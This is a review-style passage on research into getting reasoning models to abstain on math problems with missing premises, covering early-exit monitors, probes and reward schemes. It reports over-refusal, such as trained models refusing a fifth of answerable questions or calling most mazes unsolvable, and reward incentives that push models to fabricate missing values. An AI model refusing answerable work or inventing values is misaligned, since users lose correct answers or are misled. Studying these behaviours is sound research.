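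The ablation doesn't show how much the probe's timing matters, because Liu and colleagues don't report inserting the same warning at a random point or at the start of every trace. If either worked as well, the probe would be unnecessary.

### Stopping when the answer looks settled

Researchers developed most early-exit methods for answerable problems, to stop models from rechecking answers they already have. Liu and colleagues compared their method with two of these, Dynasor-CoT and DEER.

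Dynasor-CoT comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. At regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, the software adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and records the answer the model gives. It then deletes the exchange and lets the model continue. The reasoning ends once enough of the recent answers agree:

Cₖ = (number of the last w answers that equal the latest one) / w ≥ τ

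Here w is the number of answers compared and τ is the required share. If the last four answers to the pizza problem were 3, 8, 3 and 3, C would be 0.75. Answers that contain a hesitation such as "wait" don't count. On one set of competition problems, a reasoning model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could already give the correct answer after a median of 830.

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes DEER, which uses confidence instead of agreement to decide when to stop. When the model is about to write "Wait", the software makes it give a trial answer and averages the probabilities of the most likely token at each step of that answer. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. In the 2026 conference version, Yang and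 colleagues report that DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% on average across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, while accuracy rose by 0.3% to 5.0%.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues had Dynasor-CoT stop the reasoning after three identical answers in a row and DEER stop it at a confidence of 0.95. Models abstained on 35.9% to 66.2% of unanswerable SUM problems with Dynasor-CoT and 24.3% to 63.9% with DEER. Every model abstained more often than without intervention, since "I don't know" can be the repeated or confident answer. But both methods tended to increase fabrication, and no model abstained as often as with the probe and warning. Dynasor-CoT also lowered accuracy on answerable SUM problems by up to 7 points. On the Qwen3 models, both methods saved more tokens than the probe and warning did. For Qwen3-14B, responses to unanswerable SUM problems averaged 1,375 tokens with Dynasor-CoT,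 1,749 with DEER and 2,311 with the probe and warning.

Neither agreement between a model's answers nor its confidence shows whether a premise is missing, because a model that has assumed the pizza has 12 slices will confidently answer 3 every time.

Agreement can mislead even on answerable problems. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 stopping rules based on it. None saved enough tokens while keeping accuracy within the limits they had set in advance. With one rule that saved 32% of the tokens, 10.6% of the stops returned an answer that the model would have changed if it had continued. Continuing would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of those 216 cases and lost a correct one in only 16.

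Many of the repeated answers seem to be placeholders that the model produces because it is required to answer. When Mo and colleagues asked for an answer in two different wordings at the same point in the trace, the replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third. On a missing-premise problem, such a placeholder would be a fabricated answer.

DEER met the same limits, losing as little as 0.3 points of accuracy while saving 28% of the tokens. It did worse when Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, reran it on five sets of answerable problems, where it lowered average accuracy from 91.0% to 88.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 84.4% to 78.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Mo and colleagues searched for good DEER settings, which may explain the difference. Confidence is also less reliable in some models than in others. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports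 that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to end its reasoning by itself after the trial answer. Without that requirement, accuracy on MATH 500 fell.

### Choosing the trigger

Liu and colleagues also triggered the warning without using hidden states. Their software prompted the model for an answer at each "wait" and inserted the warning under one of three conditions: a single "I don't know", three in a row, or one with a confidence above 0.95. The table gives the abstention rate on unanswerable problems in percent, first for SUM and then for UMWP.

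| Model | Probe | One "I don't know" | Three in a row | Confident "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.9 / 54.7 | 53.1 / 51.0 | 47.9 / 45.3 | 37.0 / 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.9 / 77.3 | 41.6 / 61.3 | 35.7 / 57.3 | 31.2 / 54.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.3 / 60.3 | 67.3 / 53.7 | 62.3 / 50.0 | 53.9 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3 / 87.3 | 67.3 / 91.3 | 61.6 / 87.3 | 64.3 / 90.3 |
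| Qwen3-14B | 78.2 / 92.7 | 74.3 / 92.0 | 67.9 / 87.3 | 71.5 / 92.0 |

The probe was the best trigger on SUM, but its training problems also came from SUM. Its lead over triggering on a single "I don't know" was smaller on UMWP for every model, and for Qwen3-8B the simpler trigger did better. The probe might lose more of its advantage on problems unlike its training data.

A single "I don't know" is the most sensitive of the three text-based triggers, but it also causes the most false alarms. The largest drop in accuracy it caused on answerable SUM problems was 6 points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and this shrank to 1 point under the confidence condition.

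### Monitors that read only the text

Traces often mention the missing information, so a monitor may not need hidden states. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". They drew their list of 102 phrases from traces on complete GSM8K problems and on versions with information removed. Every 250 tokens, the software divides the number of phrases so far by the length of the trace and stops the model if the result exceeds a threshold.

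To set the threshold, they run the model on complete problems only and record the highest density in each trace. With 99 traces and a target of at most 5% false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. If new complete problems resemble those used to set the threshold, the chance of stopping on one is at most 5%. Training a probe, by contrast, requires examples of defective problems, and Xie and colleagues argue that developers can't foresee every way users will leave out information.

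In SOMA, a second model reads the trace and judges what the reasoning model is doing. Qian and colleagues pause the reasoning model about every 256 tokens. A fast decision model called Jev then estimates the probability p that the trace has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still working toward a definite answer. The software keeps a running score S:

S ← max{0, S + ln(p / (1 − p))}

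A probability above 0.5 raises the score S, and one below 0.5 lowers it. When S first rises above zero, the software inserts a reminder to check whether the problem gives everything needed, and resets S. If S then reaches a second threshold, the software ends the reasoning, fills in "I don't know" and has the model write the reason. For Qwen3-8B, this threshold is 4. A judgment of p = 0.8 adds 1.39, so three such judgments in a row after the reminder are enough to end the reasoning.

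Qian and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the SUM and UMWP test sets. They report that abstention rose from 70.5% to 87.2% in one model and by 21 points in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' because the token limit was 32,768 rather than the 10,000 used in Liu's tests. SOMA targets only traces in which the model has detected the defect, so it would probably miss cases like the invented shipping charge.

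### Stopping when success looks unlikely

Other methods stop the model when it seems unlikely to solve the problem, whatever the reason. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) train a linear classifier on the hidden state of the question's last token to predict, before the reasoning starts, whether the model will solve the problem. On problems from four mathematics competitions, the classifiers were right 96.7% to 98.9% of the time for four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

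If the classifier predicts failure, the software starts the response by stating that the question is beyond the model's ability, and the model outlines a possible approach. In a second version, the software tracks expressions of confidence and doubt during the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the better version for each model cut token use on failed problems by 62.7% to 93.6%. Accuracy across all problems fell by at most 3.1 points in either version.

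Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly be detecting difficulty, which limits its use on problems with missing premises. The pizza problem looks easy, so a classifier trained on hard competition problems might not stop the model. If it did, the user would read that the problem was too hard, when the useful response is to ask for the number of slices.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action with a fixed payoff r between 0 and 1. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of continuing, V, is therefore the probability that the model's final answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far. The rule is to abstain as soon as

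V < r

Suppose the reward for abstaining, r, is 0.3, and the chance of a correct answer, V, falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and then to 0.25 as an attempt goes wrong. The model stops at the third point, because abstaining is worth more than a 25% chance of a correct answer. If the model abstains on a share α of problems and answers the rest with accuracy S, its average reward is αr + (1 − α)S.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with an exact V, this rule never does worse on average than always answering. A rule that checks once at a later point can still beat it if a trace that looks hopeless would have recovered. In practice, they estimate V at every token by applying a small neural network to the model's hidden states.

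They tested two models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and adjusted the threshold to make each model abstain on 90% of them. Phi-3-mini normally solves 16% of these problems. It was right on 64% of those it still answered, compared with 34% for the best competing method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best competitor. On GSM8K, where the models normally score 87% and 88%, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

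In principle, the rule should make the model abstain at once on a missing-premise problem, because no definite answer is correct and the true V is therefore zero from the start. But the estimate of V may be far from zero. Davidov and colleagues trained their networks on answerable problems, where clean arithmetic suggests a correct answer, and a calculation from an invented value can look just as clean. They didn't test missing-premise problems.

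### Practical limits

Like steering, most of these methods need access to a model's internals. Liu, Davidov and their colleagues read hidden states, and DEER needs token probabilities. The phrase counter and SOMA need only the text of the trace, but some providers hide or summarize it. SOMA and the method from Liu and colleagues also insert text into the trace as the model writes it.

The right threshold depends on the model and the problems. Liu and colleagues used different values for SUM and UMWP, but in deployment the kind of problem would be unknown. Qian and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of reasoning model, monitor and task, choosing the lowest value that minimizes the number of correct responses the intervention spoils. False stops also add up, like needless questions. If 20 of every 1,000 problems lack a premise, a 5% false-stop rate would halt 49 of the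 980 complete ones.

Forcing an answer too early also causes errors on complete problems, even when the model is on course to solve them. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut traces on MATH 500 problems after a tenth of their length. They then demanded an answer and, separately, let the model continue freely eight times. On 70% of the problems, at least three quarters of the free continuations from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode reached the correct answer. The demanded answer was correct on 34%. In one problem, the model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations gave the correct −50, but the demanded answer was 50.

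Accepting the first answer the model could be made to give lowered accuracy by 41 to 62 points across four model configurations. Wang and Zhu avoid this loss by stopping only when the free continuations agree, then using the continuations' majority answer. This shortens the main trace but uses three to five times as many tokens in total. They tested only answerable problems. On a missing-premise problem, the continuations could all contain the same assumption and reach the same fabricated answer.

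## Reward experiments on guessing and abstaining

A warning in a prompt or trace doesn't change the model, so developers have to supply it every time. Reinforcement learning changes the model's default behavior. In mathematics, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a model is never rewarded for abstaining.

### When abstaining pays

Let p be the model's probability that a problem lacks a premise, and let a be its accuracy on answerable problems. No definite answer to a missing-premise problem is correct, so an answer is correct with probability (1 − p)a. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, answering earns (1 − p)a on average and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining therefore never earns more than answering, even when the model is certain that a premise is missing.

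Now suppose that a correct abstention earns 1, while a false one, on an answerable problem, earns 0. Abstaining then earns p on average, which is better than answering when

p > (1 − p)a, or p > a / (1 + a)

For a model with 90% accuracy, this threshold is 0.47. If a false abstention receives a reward of −1, the average reward for abstaining is p − (1 − p), and the threshold rises to (1 + a) / (2 + a), or 0.66 for the same model. The penalty should therefore reduce over-refusal, but the model will also answer more problems that lack a premise.

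Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because adding a few hallucination tests would not remove the incentive to guess. They repeat the case against accuracy-based scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

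Unlike a guessed birthday, which has a small chance of being right, a fabricated number of pizza slices has none. The usual math training problems are also meant to be answerable, so training never directly rewards a fabricated value. But abstaining earns no reward on any of these problems, and the habit of always answering can carry over to problems that lack a premise. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that answer-only rewards discourage abstaining, and cites as evidence an experiment in which training on GSM8K alone made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have.

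Penalizing wrong answers can also make abstention worthwhile. Ravikumar uses a rule from 1970: abstain when the chance of a correct answer is below

(R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_correct − R_wrong)

where each R is the reward for that outcome. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the cutoff is 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy should then abstain when p exceeds 0.44. This scoring has its own weakness, because a model can do well by refusing everything. When Ravikumar applied it to published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all eight scored below zero. A system that always abstained would have beaten them.

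These thresholds apply to a model that knows p and maximizes its expected reward. Training only moves a model toward that behavior, so experiments are needed to measure how close it comes.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training set

Song and colleagues trained four models with PPO: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. None of them was a reasoning model before this training. The answer-only runs used 40,007 competition problems. In other runs, the researchers replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of these with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. A correct answer to an answerable problem earned a reward of 1, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and everything else earned 0. A run of 200 steps took about 150 GPU-hours for the larger models and 70 for the smallest.

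Answer-only training lowered abstention in all four models on all three unanswerable test sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The prompts still offered "I don't know" as a reply. The table compares answer-only training with the 10% mix, in percent.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
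|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstention on unanswerable problems* | | | | |
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| *Accuracy on answerable problems* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH 500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
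| Minerva (undergraduate) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable problems, including the UMWP problems, which people had altered. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing from the 10% mix, but its average abstention rate rose to about 90% with the 30% mix. It may have written "I don't know" too rarely at first for the reward to reinforce it.

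The 10% mix lowered each model's average accuracy on the five answerable sets by 2 to 4 points. The largest losses were on AMC 2023, but that set has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. Song and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained on answerable problems, so the losses could be abstentions or wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 85% of the GSM8K problems, so it can have abstained on at most 15% of them. It abstained on 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, so it had learned to tell many answerable and unanswerable problems apart.

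SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Song and colleagues didn't test the models on answerable factual questions, so the models may have learned to refuse factual questions of any kind.

Faulty labels may account for some of the lost accuracy, because they can reward a model for abstaining on solvable problems. The 10% mix contains about 4,000 altered problems. If 13% of them are faulty, as in the sample that Song and colleagues reviewed, the mix contains about 500 faulty problems.

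The share of unanswerable problems affects how readily a model should abstain. Without a penalty for false abstention, the threshold p > a / (1 + a) means that the model should abstain once the odds of a missing premise exceed a to 1. For a model that solves half of the answerable problems, those odds are 1 to 2. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the wording of a problem has to raise them by a factor of 4.5 before the model should abstain. At 1%, the factor is about 50. At 50%, it is only 0.5, so the model should abstain even if the wording is slight evidence that the problem is complete.

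Training with 1% unanswerable problems had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of unanswerable problems after training with 10%, and on 95% after training with 30% or 50%. As the share rose from zero to half, its average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%.

### Does answer-only training always reduce abstention?

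Three other studies include comparable runs, which served as baselines or ablations for their own methods.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained three models on complete problems only, as a baseline for a method that also rewards asking for the missing value. Their Behavior Score gives 0 for a silent fabrication, 25 for an answer with a stated assumption, 50 for abstaining, 75 for a conditional answer and 100 for asking a question. They average the score over 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises.

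In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) left the unanswerable problems out of training for one version of their model. They still penalized each false abstention by 1, so this reward discouraged abstention more strongly than a pure answer-only reward would.

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* used puzzles and competition mathematics for its ablations without unsolvable problems. False abstentions earned 0 in the runs below. There was a separate reward for admitting that a solvable problem was too hard.

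| Study and measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, abstention on UMWP | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% | 8% |
| Tong and colleagues, Behavior Score | Qwen3-8B | 22.81 | 8.66 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 29.20 | 5.29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.28 | 6.18 |
| Tong and colleagues, abstention on UMWP | Qwen3-8B | 72.57% | 74.11% |
| Liang and colleagues, abstention | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.9% | 4.4% |
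| *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, detection of unsolvable problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.7% | 68.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 62.6% |
| | Llama3-8B-Distill | 34.6% | 4.1% |

The models' starting points explain some of the differences. Before reinforcement learning, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen3 models on examples they had generated, so the falls in Behavior Score may reflect the loss of a recently taught habit. Llama had no such fine-tuning and started near zero, so its score could hardly fall. It rose by only 3 points on the team's own benchmark, but doubled on UMWP, from 12.38 to 24.73.

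The "before" figure for Liang and colleagues' model comes from the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of abstention. The version trained without unanswerable problems probably had the same fine-tuning first. If so, reinforcement learning almost erased what the model had learned from those examples.

Qwen3-8B's stable abstention rate on UMWP is harder to reconcile with Song and colleagues' results. Tong and colleagues added the "I don't know" sentence to the prompt when measuring abstention rate, but not when measuring the Behavior Score. After answer-only training, the model's Behavior Score on UMWP was 8.84. Abstentions, conditional answers and questions each score at least 50, so together they made up at most about 18% of its responses. With the added sentence, the model abstained 74% of the time, so answer-only training had left its ability to abstain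 on request intact.

Song and colleagues' models almost never abstained after answer-only training, although their prompts contained the same sentence. The models may have learned to ignore the sentence because it appeared in every training prompt and following it never earned a reward. Liang and colleagues' prompts also invited "I don't know", and their model lost points for using it on answerable problems. Tong and colleagues mention adding the sentence only for the abstention test. None of these studies tested this explanation by training the same model with and without the sentence.

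The increases for the two smaller Qwen3 models came mostly from puzzles. In one puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to make 24, Qwen3-4B's detection of impossible cases rose from 17% to 92%. A model that searches more thoroughly for a solution is also more likely to find that none exists. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose only from 14.8% to 24.0%. Thorough calculation is less likely to help the model detect a missing value, because the arithmetic works whatever number it invents.

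Answer-only training often suppresses abstention, but the size of the effect depends on the prompt, the problems and what the model learned beforehand. Developers can't assume that a model trained this way has lost the ability to abstain, or that it will abstain without being told that it can.

### Paying more for the right reason

Rewarding a model only for saying "I don't know" doesn't teach it to say what is missing. Liang and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable problem and 1.0 if the model also correctly identified the missing information. On answerable problems, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Using the correct response format added 1 point in every case.

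Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained in two stages. The first used 4,600 examples in which DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about a question, then either answered it or abstained and stated what was missing. The questions came from AbstentionBench and covered mathematics, medicine, ethics and other subjects. The second stage ran 100 steps of GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable, and took roughly 20 GPU-hours. A 3-billion-parameter model compared each stated reason with a reference to determine whether the response earned the extra 0.7 reward.

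The model's ability to identify the gap affects when it should abstain. If c is the chance that its reason passes, a correct abstention is worth v = 0.3 + 0.7c on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (1 + a) / (1 + a + v)

With 90% accuracy, this gives a threshold of 0.66 if the reason always passes and 0.86 if it never does. The checking model accepted only 61 of 174 sampled reasons for SUM problems, while OpenAI's stronger o4-mini accepted 153. At the checking model's acceptance rate, the threshold would be about 0.78.

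On the mathematics part of the test set, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 6.4% to 68.6%, and it gave a correct reason on 61.8% of them. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 55.0% and gave a correct reason on 48.8%. Over-refusal fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 71.2%. The test conditions were favorable because the test problems came from the same collections as the training problems.

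The next table shows the effect of each part of the method across all subjects, in percent. The penalty applies to false abstentions. The share with a correct reason is out of all unanswerable questions, and o4-mini judged the reasons.

| Version | Abstention | Correct reason | Accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
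| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 53.3 | 12.5 |
| Both stages, no reward for the reason | 64.5 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Both stages, no penalty | 82.4 | 63.8 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| Both stages, penalty 0.5 | 63.9 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 22.8 |
| Both stages, penalty 1 (Abstain-R1) | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |

Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement in abstention without any training. The untrained model's prompt already asked for "I don't know" in a fixed format, and only replies in that format counted, so its 9.4% abstention rate may partly reflect trouble with the format. Training added 9 points of abstention and 7 points of accuracy over the model prompted with examples.

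Rewarding correct reasons raised the share of questions for which the model gave one by only 5 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning mattered much more. Without it, the model learned to abstain but rarely gave an acceptable reason, so it seldom earned the extra 0.7 reward that would have reinforced doing so.

The penalty's effect broadly matches the incentive argument. Without it, the model abstained on 36.2% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 should have made the model abstain less, but it abstained slightly more on unanswerable questions and less on answerable ones. That difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

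Even with the full penalty, Abstain-R1 refused 20.4% of all answerable questions. The version trained without unanswerable problems refused 0.5% and answered 67.5% correctly, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 refused almost no answerable mathematics problems, so nearly all of these refusals were in other subjects.

### Training on contradictions and impossible puzzles

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* also penalizes false abstention, but its unsolvable problems contain contradictions or have no solution. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct verdict of "unsolvable", and −0.5 for a false verdict of "unsolvable". The researchers chose the penalty with a weak model in mind. Without it, a model that solves only 10% of the solvable problems should declare a problem unsolvable whenever the probability that it is unsolvable exceeds 0.09. The model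 could then settle into rejecting almost every problem before it learns to solve any. The penalty raises that threshold to 0.375.

A different reply, "beyond my capabilities", was for solvable problems that the model found too hard. Its reward was proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of correct responses in the model's current group of attempts and τ is a target that rises during training. The reply therefore earned a positive reward only on problems where β was below τ.

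The training set has 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable. Only 32 of the unsolvable ones are mathematics problems, adapted from the AIME, an American high-school competition. The others are mazes, number puzzles and route-finding puzzles, and software checked that each had no solution. For the AIME problems, a DeepSeek model solved each original problem, planned a contradiction and rewrote the problem to include it.

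In one test problem, a solver discovers the contradiction only after finding the answer. The original problem asks for the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The answer is 5694. The altered version adds that N must leave the same remainder on division by 7 as Q + R, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1000. But 5694 leaves a remainder of 3, while Q + R = 5 + 694 = 699 leaves a remainder of 6.

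The table shows each model before and after training, in percent. The overall figures weight seven test sets equally, and only one of them covers mathematics.

| Model | Solvable, all | Unsolvable, all | Solvable, AIME | Unsolvable, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0 → 25.5 | 41.7 → 76.4 | 38.3 → 35.4 | 21.2 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 |
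| Llama3-8B-Distill | 15.9 → 51.3 | 34.6 → 58.9 | 35.0 → 43.3 | 39.4 → 44.7 |

The gains in mathematics were much smaller than the overall gains, but Qwen3-4B still ended up detecting more of the AIME contradictions than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.0% of the solvable AIME problems but recognized only 21.2% of the contradictory ones. These percentages are rough because there were only 47 contradictory AIME problems.

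The study doesn't report how often the models called solvable problems unsolvable. Its "rejection rate", 6.9% for the trained Qwen3-4B, covers only the reply "beyond my capabilities". That model failed 30.6% of the solvable problems, so it wrongly called at most that share unsolvable. The missing figure matters for the maze results, where Qwen3-1.7B solved no mazes before or after training, but its detection rate on impossible easy mazes rose from 85.6% to 95.2%. It may simply have learned to call most mazes unsolvable.

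The penalty worked only when training included unsolvable problems. In shorter runs without them, the penalty cut Qwen3-1.7B's detection rate from 68.8% to 4.2%, because the model was never rewarded for calling a problem unsolvable. With unsolvable problems included, the penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 84.8% to 81.5% and raised its accuracy on solvable problems from 60.6% to 62.6%. In a separate test after 40 training steps, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 reduced detection by 6 points and improved accuracy by only 1 point.

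### Whether this training helps with missing values

A problem with a contradiction or a missing premise doesn't have exactly one answer, so a model could learn to check for that in general. But a careful solver can run into a contradiction while calculating, as in the problem about N. A missing value produces no such conflict, so the model has to check whether the text gave the number. The verdict "unsolvable" is also less useful when a number is missing, because it doesn't show that one more value would make the problem solvable.

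The study doesn't test its models on problems with missing values, so it provides no direct evidence of transfer to them. Its tests on two new kinds of puzzle suggest that transfer isn't guaranteed. After training, Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable logic-grid puzzles rose from 69.0% to 87.0%, but its detection of impossible sliding-tile puzzles reached only 15.8%, up from zero. Song and colleagues' training data mixed contradictions with missing and vague conditions, and their results don't show how much each contributed.

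Even training on problems with missing premises may not transfer well if the problems are too uniform. Tong and colleagues compared sources of training problems for Qwen3-8B, using a reward that also favored questions and conditional answers. The model's Behavior Score was 15.41 after training on problems modeled on Ouyang's food-price generator, compared with 47.35 after training on SUM problems.

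## Training experiments on early verdicts and shorter reasoning

A reward that depends only on the final response is the same whether the model reasons for 200 tokens or 8,000, so it does little to stop a model that notices a missing value early and then keeps looking for a way around it. Two 2026 studies also reward how the model reaches its response. Gu and colleagues train models to decide whether a question is answerable before they start solving it. Tsvilodub and colleagues train models to stop soon after they first mention missing information.

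### A verdict before the solution

Gu and colleagues call their method Judge-Then-Solve (JTS). The trained model opens its trace with a short block in three parts:

1. Audit: the model lists what the question gives and what it needs.
2. Check: it compares the two lists and notes anything missing.
3. Verdict: it writes "answerable" or "unanswerable".

The pizza problem doesn't give the total number of slices, so the check results in a verdict of "unanswerable". The trace ends there, and the response identifies which number is missing. If the verdict is "answerable", the model reasons as usual and gives its solution.

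HalluClean screens problems in a separate call, but JTS puts the verdict and the solution in the same response, so the model itself has to stop. The system prompt includes instructions for this format during both stages of training. Gu and colleagues don't report how the untrained models respond to these instructions alone, and their prompting baseline uses a different prompt. Some of the gain from JTS may therefore come from the instructions.

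The training questions come from Fan and colleagues' missing-premise sets and include some questions with no missing premise. In the first stage, the models learn from 1,091 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers told GPT-5.2 in advance whether each question was answerable and, if it was, gave it the correct answer. The models therefore learn how to format a verdict more than how to reach one.

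The second stage uses GRPO, with eight questions per step and eight responses to each. It ran for 300 steps on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 400 on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Training took about eight hours on eight H200 GPUs.

### How the rewards add up

Four rewards make up the total:

R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length

The format reward is 1 if the block has the right structure and the model then stops or continues as its verdict requires. The consistency reward is 1 if the model abstains after an "unanswerable" verdict or answers after an "answerable" one. Only responses that earn both rewards receive the task reward, which is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o judges the final responses.

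The table gives the totals for responses in the correct format. The ± 0.1 is the range of the length reward.

| Question | Verdict | Final response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Premise missing | Answerable | Fabricates | 2 ± 0.1 |
| Premise missing | Unanswerable | Fabricates | 1 ± 0.1 |
| Premise missing | Answerable | Abstains | 1 |
| Answerable | Answerable | Correct | 3 |
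| Answerable | Answerable | Wrong | 2 ± 0.1 |
| Answerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 ± 0.1 |

With these totals, a model with 90% accuracy has an abstention threshold of 0.66, the same as under a simple penalty of 1 for false abstention. But the totals also discourage the model from changing course after its verdict. If it writes "answerable" and discovers halfway through its calculation that a premise is missing, it earns 1 for abstaining and about 2 for inventing the value. This could be a problem for questions like the one about the erased number on the blackboard, where finding the gap takes algebra. Gu and colleagues didn't test their models on SUM, the dataset that question comes from.

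The length reward applies only to failures. Let Lᵢ be the number of tokens in response i. The software rescales it to run from 0 for the shortest failure of its kind in the batch to 1 for the longest:

L̃ᵢ = (Lᵢ − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

The reward is then

- 0.2 (0.5 − L̃ᵢ) if a premise is missing and the model failed to abstain
- 0.2 (L̃ᵢ − 0.5) if the question is answerable and the model failed to answer it correctly

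Suppose three responses to missing-premise questions fabricate a value, using 400, 1,000 and 2,400 tokens. Their rescaled lengths are 0, 0.3 and 1, so their length rewards are +0.1, +0.04 and −0.1. Three failures of the same lengths on answerable questions would receive rewards with the opposite signs. These rewards are meant to discourage long searches for a missing value and encourage more complete work on answerable questions.

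GRPO can magnify the effect of the length reward, even though that reward is at most 0.1 and total rewards range from 1 to 3. Suppose all eight responses to a missing-premise question fabricate a value after an "answerable" verdict. Each earns 2 before the length reward, so without that reward the model would learn nothing from them. If the length reward raises four of the totals to 2.1 and lowers the other four to 1.9, the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by this standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The model is then strongly trained toward shorter fabrications, and because none of the eight responses abstained, it has no example of abstaining to learn from.

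### Results on questions with missing information

The table shows detection, abstention and abstention given detection as percentages, followed by the average number of tokens. Each figure is an average across math and non-math questions.

| Version | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
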